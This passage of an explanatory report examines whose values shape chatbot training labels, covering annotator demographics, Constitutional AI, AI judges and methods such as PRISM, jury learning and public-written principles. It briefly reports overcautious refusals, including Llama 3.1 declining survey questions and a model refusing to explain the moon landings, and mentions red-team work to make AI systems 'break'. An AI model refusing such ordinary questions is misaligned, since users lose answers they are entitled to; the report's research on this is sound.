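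Some models also refuse to answer. Llama 3.1 did not answer any of the 30 versions of Nguyen and Ahmad's questions about whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. These subjects are among those that best distinguish one country's values from another's.

Such flaws could easily shift a model's measured position from one side of Germany's to the other. They are less likely to explain why studies using survey questions, personal dilemmas and ratings of everyday actions all found that models' answers matched those of people in some rich countries better than those of people in much of Africa. The best-supported causes are the original training text and the sample answers used in tuning. Instructions could plausibly have an influence too, but researchers have not yet measured it separately.

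The work annotators do also helps explain why models' values differ from theirs. A large share of the world's annotators tag images or transcribe speech, and these labels don't affect a chatbot's answers about marriage. Even those who compare chatbot answers often choose between two that express much the same values.

### Did African annotators teach chatbots to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' influence concerns the word "delve", which ChatGPT used much more often than most people do. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that ChatGPT might have learned to use it so often from African annotators, because the word is more common in Nigerian business English.

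In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because researchers were writing with chatbots. They found no evidence that the models' design or original training text caused the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback contributing to it, but people in an online experiment reacted differently to "delve" than to the other words.

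Their 2025 follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, provides stronger evidence about feedback. Juzek and Ward imitated how developers collect preference comparisons and found that participants consistently preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words. Annotators' tastes could therefore explain some of the words that chatbots overuse.

This does not show that the tastes were African. Researchers would also need to find that African annotators choose such words more often than other annotators do, and that enough of them worked on the relevant data. There is little public evidence for the second point. Among the InstructGPT contractors who reported a nationality, probably one was Zimbabwean and none was Kenyan or Nigerian. OpenAI's workers in Nairobi labelled harmful passages for a detector, which would not have taught ChatGPT to prefer one harmless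 word to another. OpenAI has not described the annotators for its later models, so the claim could still be true of those models.

Even if the claim were true, it would be evidence about style rather than values. A Nigerian annotator might prefer a formal answer to a casual one without having any chance to express a view on religion or the family. *Value Drifts* suggests this is common, since the answers in most comparisons differ more in style than in values.

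A taste that annotators share across countries can also have a large effect. Suppose 60% of annotators in every country slightly prefer the more formal of two answers. The score gap would be ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and under the assumptions of the earlier example, the chatbot would give the formal answer more than 99.9% of the time, whether the annotators worked in Lagos or Houston.

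## What changes when experts and AI models replace crowd workers?

Developers are replacing general crowd workers with graduates and professionals for work that needs specialist knowledge, and with AI models for judgements that people used to make. Hiring experts doesn't necessarily move the work to rich countries, since some very technical labelling goes to annotators from India and Nigeria. When a model does the judging, the values in the labels come mainly from whoever wrote its instructions and from its training, which may include older human labels.

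### Work for dermatologists, poets and biologists

Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Scale AI's Outlier find specialists for AI developers. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It offered up to $250 an hour to dermatologists and up to $150 to poets.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes the work of Katya (not her real name), a Mercor contractor who had lost her career in content marketing to AI. On her first project, she wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Managers called the customer only "the client". On her next project, she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and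 Vietnam practising their English.

A list of criteria can have more influence than a single preference comparison, because a model can use the list to score thousands of answers. For example, a doctor might write that a good answer tells a patient directly about a terminal illness, although doctors in some countries often speak to the family first. A chatbot trained on this criterion would learn one country's professional custom as if it were medical knowledge.

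The word "expert" can also be misleading. An American biologist with a PhD told researchers that a company had recruited specialists in her field, then given them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier said that someone without a business background had marked down one of their answers.

### Where do the experts live?

News reports place some of these contractors in the United States but don't give a breakdown by country. Mint interviewed a video editor in Houston who captions clips for Mercor. But Mercor began by matching technology companies with engineers abroad, 凤凰网 reports, so it has never recruited only Americans. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia to win clients there, which is weak evidence of where its workers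 live.

How these companies recruit could affect which countries their workers come from. Applicants usually have a video interview with an AI avatar, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the software assesses their enunciation and pacing as well as their answers. This could put people with unfamiliar accents at a disadvantage, although nobody seems to have published pass rates by country.

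*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the best survey of American data workers. Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The vendors included Mercor, but the survey covers the whole range of American data work, not just expert firms.

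The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Of those who reported their race or ethnicity, 80% were white, close to the figure for Anthropic's workers in 2022. About a third had a disability, and some said they did this work because they could do it from home.

The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. They also surveyed only people in the United States. The results are good evidence that a low-paid American workforce exists, but they can't show its share of the world's annotators.

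Pay for skilled work still depends on location. Fan Yang has interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia, and in *An AI job boom?* (2026) she reports that people with a doctorate or similar qualification can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour if they live in the Global North. Such tasks are rare. Most of her interviewees did general labelling, often for A$6 a day or less. Workers in China can't use American platforms, and those who hide their location to gain access risk losing their accounts.

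### Engineers from India and Nigeria

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare breakdown of skilled annotators by country. The researchers, who work at the chip company Nvidia, wanted to test AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Annotators watched an agent attempt a task, such as building a spreadsheet and copying its chart into a presentation. At every step, they recorded which part of the task the agent was working on, whether that part was possible, and whether the agent had made progress on it or finished it. One task could take an annotator up to 20 hours.

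The vendor recruited people with a degree and at least six months' experience of labelling this kind of work, then tested their English and their knowledge of the Linux operating system. The project used 25 annotators and reviewers, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Country | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| India | 56% | 14 |
| Nigeria | 24% | 6 |
| Brazil | 8% | 2 |
| Pakistan | 8% | 2 |
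| Ethiopia | 4% | 1 |

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether "country" means residence or nationality, but every annotator had one or the other in the Global South. More than half of the annotators on coding tasks had an engineering degree, as did 40% of those on the other tasks.

The annotators' values probably made little difference to most of these labels. Two people working separately agreed almost perfectly on which part of a task the agent was attempting (0.987 on Cohen's kappa) and nearly as well on whether it was possible (0.847). Agreement on toxic comments and red-team attacks is usually far lower. Whether a file is open doesn't depend on where the annotator grew up. OSWorld-Pro is good evidence that employers can find advanced technical skills in poorer countries, but it doesn't show that they hire there for work on moral or political questions.

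### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of AI feedback in which the judging model follows a short list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic used this feedback to train models to be harmless and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

The method starts with a chatbot that people have trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. Researchers give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot explains how. They then show it a principle and ask it to criticise its answer and write a better one. The new answer might say that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeat this several times with different principles, then train a model to give the revised answers. Anthropic used 182,831 prompts, 42,496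 of which people had written for its red-teaming project.

In the next stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A judging model reads both, together with one of 16 principles chosen at random, and has to reply "A" or "B". The researchers don't just record its choice. They use the probabilities it gives to the two replies:

label for A = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and "B" a probability of 0.02, the label for A is 0.75. A reward model learns from these labels much as it would if 75 of 100 annotators had preferred A. The rest of the training works like ordinary RLHF.

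Anthropic trained its reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the total. Crowd workers who compared the finished chatbots judged the one trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels.

### Whose values does a model judge apply?

The people who write the principles have far more influence than any annotator. Each of the 16 principles guided about 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons on average. Changing one sentence in a principle could affect all of those comparisons, while an annotator who changed her mind about one answer would affect a single label. Anthropic's researchers admitted they had chosen the original principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

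In 2023, Anthropic published a new list of principles for its chatbot Claude, drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. One principle was to avoid answers that people outside the West might find offensive. But a model judging answers can apply that principle only if it can identify what people in, say, Bangladesh find offensive, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that models' knowledge of local opinion is limited.

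In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. The company says Claude uses this document to write training examples and rank possible answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach. A model reads OpenAI's safety policy and drafts an answer, a second model scores the draft against the policy, and OpenAI trains the model on the best drafts without showing it the policy again. Nobody has to label individual answers. At both companies, staff decide what the document says, although some researchers have asked members of the public to write principles instead.

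The judge's own training matters too, because no policy covers every case. OSWorld-Pro shows how a judge can differ from people who have clear rules and plenty of information. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the same recordings as their annotators. It was almost as good as the annotators at recognising which parts of a task the agent had finished (94.1% correct, compared with 95.6%). But the annotators considered the agent's goal impossible in 15.3% of cases, while the model did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and only 5.1% when it reasoned for longest.

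This tendency matters more in a model that makes every judgement than in a single annotator. If one annotator in 25 is too optimistic, the other 24 can outvote her, but the model has the same tendency each time, and asking it again won't correct it. Wang and colleagues could detect the problem on a question about software by comparing the model with people who agreed closely. A similar tendency would be harder to notice on a question about religion, because people disagree so much.

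An AI model that judges chatbot responses may have learned some of its tendencies from earlier human annotators. GPT-4, for example, may pass on its annotators' preferences to chatbots tuned on its judgments. AI feedback can therefore make the human source of a value harder to trace without removing it.

Much of the appeal of AI models is their low cost. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the whole OSWorld-Pro dataset for about $250, while human annotation took more than 5,000 hours.

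### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Model output also gets into human data without the requester's knowledge. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of workers used one (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). When they asked workers not to use chatbots and showed the text as an image that couldn't be copied, the estimate fell from 28% to 16%.

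Summaries are tedious to write and easy for a chatbot, so these figures are probably high for crowd work in general. Later measurements vary enormously:

| Study | Platform and period | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries probably written by a model | 33% to 35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Participants who probably used a model in a short survey | 8% |
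| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | The same | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions made with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) compared the two platforms using the same questions about drones and privacy. The study had only about 50 participants on each platform and identified chatbot use mainly from copying and pasting, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. Since all the participants lived in the United States, the difference is between platforms rather than countries.

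The 1% figure comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the users had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but most did so rarely. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This is the strongest evidence so far because it doesn't rely on guesses about who wrote a text. However, it doesn't cover other chatbots, and about three-quarters of the participants used at least one of those more than once a month.

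More than half of the AI-assisted submissions included an opinion or another personal response, and about half involved a rating, a choice or an exact answer. Both kinds of response are common in annotation. Requesters paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted work, and for all 60 submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researchers could see whether the requester paid.

Firms that hire experts also have workers who use AI to do their tasks. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to write their criticism of AI models, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing so. Nvidia's vendor looked for repeated patterns and suspiciously fast work.

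When crowd workers use chatbots, their answers become less diverse because different people submit the same model's answer. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similarity score of 46% for the summaries probably written by a model, compared with 27% for those probably written by people. The model-written summaries also kept more of the important keywords, so a requester who checked only for quality might have preferred them.

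The effect on national differences depends on how many people do this. Take the earlier example of a comment that 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B would flag. Suppose a share s of annotators in both countries submit the answer of a chatbot that always flags the comment, while the rest give their own opinion. The shares who flag it become:

A: 0.6(1 − s) + s

B: 0.4(1 − s) + s

| Annotators who use the chatbot | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Gap |
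|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1% | 60.4% | 40.6% | 19.8 points |
| 30% | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| 80% | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

If 1% of the annotators use the chatbot, it hardly affects the labels. Once more than a sixth use it, most labels from B flag the comment, even though most people there wouldn't. A requester could then pay for annotators in many countries and get a majority label that reflects the chatbot's answer.

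No similar measurements exist for the countries that supply much of the world's annotation. Sehgal and colleagues studied workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, and working in a supervised Nairobi office with restricted computers may be very different from working on Prolific.

### What people still do for safety

Human annotators still try to provoke harmful answers, label disturbing material and check the work of AI judges. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. One GlobalLogic contractor described queues of material on racism, suicide and the sexual abuse of children.

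How these workers are paid can affect which dangers they find. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had two hours to make an AI system "break" and earned nothing if they failed. A worker paid this way has good reason to repeat an attack that usually works instead of trying a new one, such as an insult that only people in their region would recognise.

Annotators also decide what goes into tests. Before labelling anything for OSWorld-Pro, they rated each task on how clear, specific and safe it was, and skipped any that scored below 5 out of 5. This gave a small group, mostly from India and Nigeria, a say in what counted as a safe request.

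Checking an AI judge takes far fewer human labels than training a model. Sehgal and colleagues used a model to find the assisted submissions in their data and compared its classifications with human labels for 100 submissions. A developer could check a safety judge the same way before using it to score millions of answers, which would give the few people who do the checking a great deal of influence. If they are all American, they may approve a judge that fails to flag insults common in Nigeria.

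### Has the work moved to richer countries?

There isn't enough evidence to say whether the Global South's share of annotation has risen or fallen. That would require comparable figures for the same kind of work from at least two different years, and developers have mostly stopped describing their annotators.

The few available figures are weak evidence of a shift towards poorer countries, because the samples are tiny and come from different companies and tasks. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality in 2022 were probably from the Global South, and so were all 25 people who worked on OSWorld-Pro in 2026. News reports about American lawyers and scientists give the impression of a shift towards richer countries, partly because American journalists write most of them.

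The evidence that some general work is disappearing is slightly better. All ten people Yang interviewed said they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. Sama's redundancies in Nairobi are weaker evidence, since they followed the loss of one client and may have had little to do with automation.

Even a complete count of workers might not show whose values influence a chatbot most. If a company replaced 1,000 Kenyan annotators with a model that follows principles written by ten people in San Francisco, the Global South's share of the remaining annotators could stay the same while its influence on the company's chatbot fell sharply.

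## How could labels be made to represent more people?

Hiring annotators in more countries makes labels represent more people only if the annotators' own judgements are supposed to count. Researchers disagree about whether they should. Some want annotators to mirror the people a system affects, some want annotators with relevant knowledge or experience, and others think labels should apply a publicly justified policy, so that it doesn't matter who does the labelling.

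### Whom should annotators speak for?

The main argument for choosing annotators who mirror the public is that people should have a say in rules that affect them. This is also a sensible way to answer some questions of fact. Whether a joke offends Kenyans depends on what Kenyans think, so a fair sample of Kenyans is better evidence than a panel of Americans. Coyne (2026) goes further in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, comparing a randomly chosen, representative group of annotators to a small legislature whose decisions would give a developer a reason to act even if it disagreed with them.

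Labels that accurately represent a population will include its prejudices. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with insulting gay people, a representative panel will label the insults acceptable. People's preferences can also conflict with their own interests. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gives the example of people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful.

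People with relevant experience may notice harm that a random sample would miss. Munir and colleagues cite research showing that annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and other work showing that men rating street safety missed risks that women perceived. A panel of ten that mirrored the US population would include only one or two Black people, who could easily be outvoted on a racist insult. Coyne therefore distinguishes a representative pool, which matches the population's proportions, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of experience. He thinks diversity matters more for finding harms.

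Somebody has to decide whose experience is relevant, and a requester could choose experts who share its views. Some questions have no expert answer. A doctor can correct a chatbot's advice about a dose, but medical training doesn't settle whether the chatbot should take a side on abortion.

Supporters of a public labeling policy can point out that two people who post the same comment should get the same decision, whichever annotator reads it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowd workers. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has proposed looking for principles that people widely consider fair, even if they disagree about morality. An annotator who followed her own opinion instead of such a policy would be making a mistake.

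However, somebody has to write the policy, and publishing it doesn't make it fair. OpenAI published part of its instructions for InstructGPT, but they still reflected its own researchers' preferences. Coyne calls this use of annotators "extension", because they extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Its advantage is that the company remains clearly responsible for the results. If a company claims that its annotators speak for the public but removes those who disagree with its staff, it can shift the blame for a bad answer onto people who had no real say.

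Coyne's solution is to choose the aim separately for each kind of question:

| Question | Whose judgement should count, according to Coyne |
|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The developer's, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |
| Is this advice about a medicine's dose correct? | That of people who know the subject |
| Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? | That of a sample of the community |
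| Should the chatbot take a stance on a disputed election? | That of representatives of the public, with authority to decide |

Coyne's proposal is more convincing than using one rule for everything, but real prompts often combine several kinds of question. An answer about contraception can be medically correct, offensive to some readers and politically controversial. Coyne admits that the proposal doesn't settle how to weigh the separate judgements against one another. It would also cost more, because each kind of question would need its own annotators and instructions.

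### Can a contractor represent a country?

A contractor doesn't represent Kenya or the Philippines just by living there or being a citizen. Coyne argues that a single annotator has no authority over a system's design, and that a group has it only if its members are chosen at random or to be representative, and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Neither condition held for the InstructGPT contractors. OpenAI chose them partly for their agreement with its researchers, and told them what to prioritize. The workers at Sama labelled kinds of text that OpenAI wanted to detect, and weren't deciding on Kenya's behalf what ChatGPT should refuse to write.

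Even a random choice wouldn't make a few people a reliable guide. About four of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were Filipino. Suppose 60% of Filipinos would find an answer offensive, and OpenAI had picked four Filipinos at random. The chance that at least three of them would object is:

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.346 + 0.130 = 0.475

They would split evenly 35% of the time, and most of them would find the answer acceptable 18% of the time. So they would agree with most of the country less than half the time.

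A single contractor can still contribute knowledge. She may recognise a Tagalog insult that the other labellers would miss, and she can explain what it means without representing the views of other Filipinos.

### Recruiting by quota

To widen the range of people who judge chatbots, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people for the PRISM project in late 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They were recruited through Prolific, a platform where most workers outside Britain and the United States live in Europe or North America. To stop those workers from dominating the sample, the researchers ran separate studies in 33 countries and set quotas so that each world region had a similar number of participants. For Britain and the United States, they recruited larger samples that roughly matched the census in age, sex and ethnicity.

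Participants described their backgrounds and values, then chose what to discuss with the chatbots. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A code links each rating to the participant's profile, so researchers can see which people liked which answers.

Kirk and colleagues used the data to test whether it matters who chooses a model. They repeatedly drew groups from the British and American samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how much other people liked that model. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the population rated poorly. Groups drawn only from men, white people or those aged 45 and over tended to make worse choices for everyone else.

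An average can hide a minority's preferences. In the American sample, people overall slightly preferred models chosen by groups of 100 white people to those chosen by representative groups, but people who weren't white liked them less. No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside other models.

Model rankings also varied by region. For example, one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. But rankings also changed a great deal between random groups of 100 people, so this is weak evidence that people in Africa prefer that model.

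The project was fairly cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages came to about £15,750 before platform fees. The main objection is that 1,500 people can't represent 75 countries, especially since they all had to speak English and use Prolific. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Meta helped fund PRISM, but the researchers don't report any company using it to train a commercial chatbot.

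### Giving people different answers to choose from

Recruiting a wider range of people achieves little if all the answers they compare are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular advice. If every answer is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference.

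The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how common the problem is. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples matched to each country on characteristics such as age, sex and education. For each prompt, participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as tradition or self-expression. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people. In a set of four answers from one model, often none expressed traditional values.

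Their remedy was to ask one model to write four answers together and to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these sets also learned to favour a chosen value much more reliably. However, a version of GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences but not that people would be happier with those models.

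Meta then used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see when annotators disagree about the same answers.

Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so this approach costs far more per hour than PRISM did. The model that writes the answers also strongly influences which values people can choose. If it can produce only a stereotype of religious Indians, Indian annotators can accept or reject the stereotype but can't easily replace it. None of the five countries is in Africa. Meta released the dataset for anyone to use, but the researchers name no Meta product trained on it.

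### Reweighting the people already in the pool

A requester who can't recruit more people can give more weight to some of the existing workers' ratings. Suppose 80 Americans and 20 Indians rate a comment, and the requester wants both countries to count equally. Each country should then contribute 50 of the 100 votes, so each American's rating gets a weight of 50 / 80 = 0.625 and each Indian's rating gets a weight of 50 / 20 = 2.5.

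If 32 of the Americans (40%) and 14 of the Indians (70%) find the comment offensive, a simple count gives 46%, and the majority label is "not offensive". With the weights, it becomes:

(32 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5) / 100 = (20 + 35) / 100 = 55%

The label changes, although nobody has changed their mind. The cost is precision, because half the result now depends on 20 people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give a similarly precise result:

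(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

So the requester pays 100 people but gets only about as much precision as 64 would give. One careless rater from India can also move the result by 2.5 percentage points, four times as much as a careless rater from the United States.

Treating countries equally is itself a choice. India has about four times as many people as the United States, and a requester could weight the raters to reflect that:

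| How the countries count | Weight of each American | Weight of each Indian | Share who find it offensive | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts equally | 1 | 1 | 46% | 100 |
| Each country counts equally | 0.625 | 2.5 | 55% | 64 |
| India counts four times as much | 0.25 | 4 | 64% | 31 |

Reweighting can't add views that nobody in the pool holds. If all 20 Indians in the pool are young graduates in Bengaluru, giving them more weight makes young graduates in Bengaluru count for more, but it doesn't add the opinion of an elderly farmer in Bihar. Reweighting works best when a group is small but reasonably varied. Pollsters do it routinely, but no large AI developer is known to weight its preference comparisons by country.

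### Modelling each annotator

Another approach is to keep the disagreement between annotators. Training a classifier on the share of people who object to a comment preserves the size of a minority but not who belongs to it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that preserves both. It learns how each annotator tends to rate comments, then predicts how that person would rate a new one. The user specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and uses the median of those averages.

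The predictions were much closer to individual opinions than those of a standard classifier. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the average error fell from 0.90 to 0.61. For Black annotators, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of Reddit and Discord communities to design juries for an imaginary social network. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original annotator pool and reversed an average of 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals were concentrated among comments that annotators had disagreed about.

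Jury learning is easy to try if a dataset already records who gave each label, because it doesn't require new ones. But like reweighting, it can only draw on the people who labeled the dataset. Some moderators asked for more people with a particular combination of identities than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to leave those juries out. The moderators also chose jurors by race, gender and politics, not by country.

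A bigger objection is that the jurors never see the comment. Predicting what a Black woman would think doesn't let her consent to the decision, explain her view or change her mind. Whoever picks the jury also has a great deal of power, since a biased choice of jurors produces a biased classifier. Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies publish their juries' make-up and remain responsible for the results. One of the researchers worked at Apple, but the team doesn't report using the method in a real product.

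### Documenting the pool

Reweighting and jury learning depend on records that many datasets lack. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) propose a standard set of questions for dataset developers about how they framed the task, selected annotators and analysed the labels, which platform they used, and how they will maintain the dataset.

For safety data, a useful record would give the number of people, labels, and applicants who failed the entry test for each country, and specify whether "country" means residence or nationality. An outsider could then tell whether 20 Indians produced half the labels or only a handful, and whether the test had removed most applicants from India.

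Keeping such records takes little effort if the requester starts before the work begins, but reconstructing them afterwards may be impossible. The records can also threaten annotators' privacy. In a pool of 40 people, an entry for a Zimbabwean woman in her fifties could identify her to her employer even without a name. Publishing totals for large groups and restricting access to the detailed data would reduce the risk but make small minorities harder to study.

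A company could publish a full account of an all-American workforce of labelers without making it any more representative. No large developer is known to publish a record this complete for a current chatbot.

### Letting the public write the principles

When an AI model judges answers by following written principles, the public can influence its judgements by writing those principles. Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

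Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, offensive suggestions and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose 95% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 agree with a statement. If group 1 contains two-thirds of the participants, 77% of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it is left out.

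*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one, but it protects only groups that the software detects. Recent immigrants from Kenya might make up less than 1% of participants and be counted in one of the two groups, however strongly they disagreed with it.

About half the ideas in the public's list were also in the one Anthropic was using for Claude. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model refused to answer.

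The abstract describes the models as equally harmless, but in the detailed results the model trained on Anthropic's own principles scored slightly higher. Its lead of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

These tests don't show how closely either model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. Huang's team also merged and reworded the public's suggestions, which gave them some influence over the result.

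The participants cast 38,252 votes, about a fifth of the number of AI comparisons in Anthropic's first experiment with this kind of training. Organisers could therefore repeat the process in Kenya or the Philippines, although they would have to work in local languages and explain more to people who know little about AI. They would find it harder to decide what to do if the countries chose conflicting rules.

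Of these methods, this one has come closest to being used in a commercial chatbot. In its 2024 documentation for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding one principle from this research, on disability rights. The people sampled were all American, and Anthropic has since replaced the whole list of principles.

### Letting annotators shape the categories

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, let annotators change the questions they were given, which none of the methods described so far allow. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries, including activists and journalists, helped label news reports about violence against women. The researchers wanted to explore whether software could help journalists cover the subject more responsibly.

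The researchers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices, and participants discussed it in small groups as they tried it on real articles. Participants added categories the researchers had missed, such as using the passive voice to excuse the killer, which is common in Spanish-language news. They also pointed out that photographs can be as harmful as text, so the researchers expanded the task to include them.

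Participants remained divided over whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. Translation also caused problems. The English phrase "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a term historically used to excuse the murder of women. Gao and colleagues responded by holding separate workshops in Spanish and English. The English-speaking group pointed out the importance of terms such as "dowry death", while the Spanish-speaking group wanted to keep to the legal definitions used in Latin America.

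An ordinary quality check could easily have treated such differences as errors. For example, some news organisations name a murdered woman to honour her memory. But Korean newspapers usually withhold victims' names to protect their privacy, and some Aboriginal communities in Australia consider it deeply disrespectful to name the dead.

The method is slow. Participants in the later workshops earned $60, or $100 if they led a group, and 28 of them went on to label an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total. BeaverTails, by comparison, has safety labels for more than 330,000 pairs of questions and answers. The participants also already cared about the subject, and many came from an existing network of activists, so they brought expertise but didn't represent their countries. No large developer took part. A company could still use workshops like these to write its categories and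 instructions, then pay a larger group of annotators to apply them.
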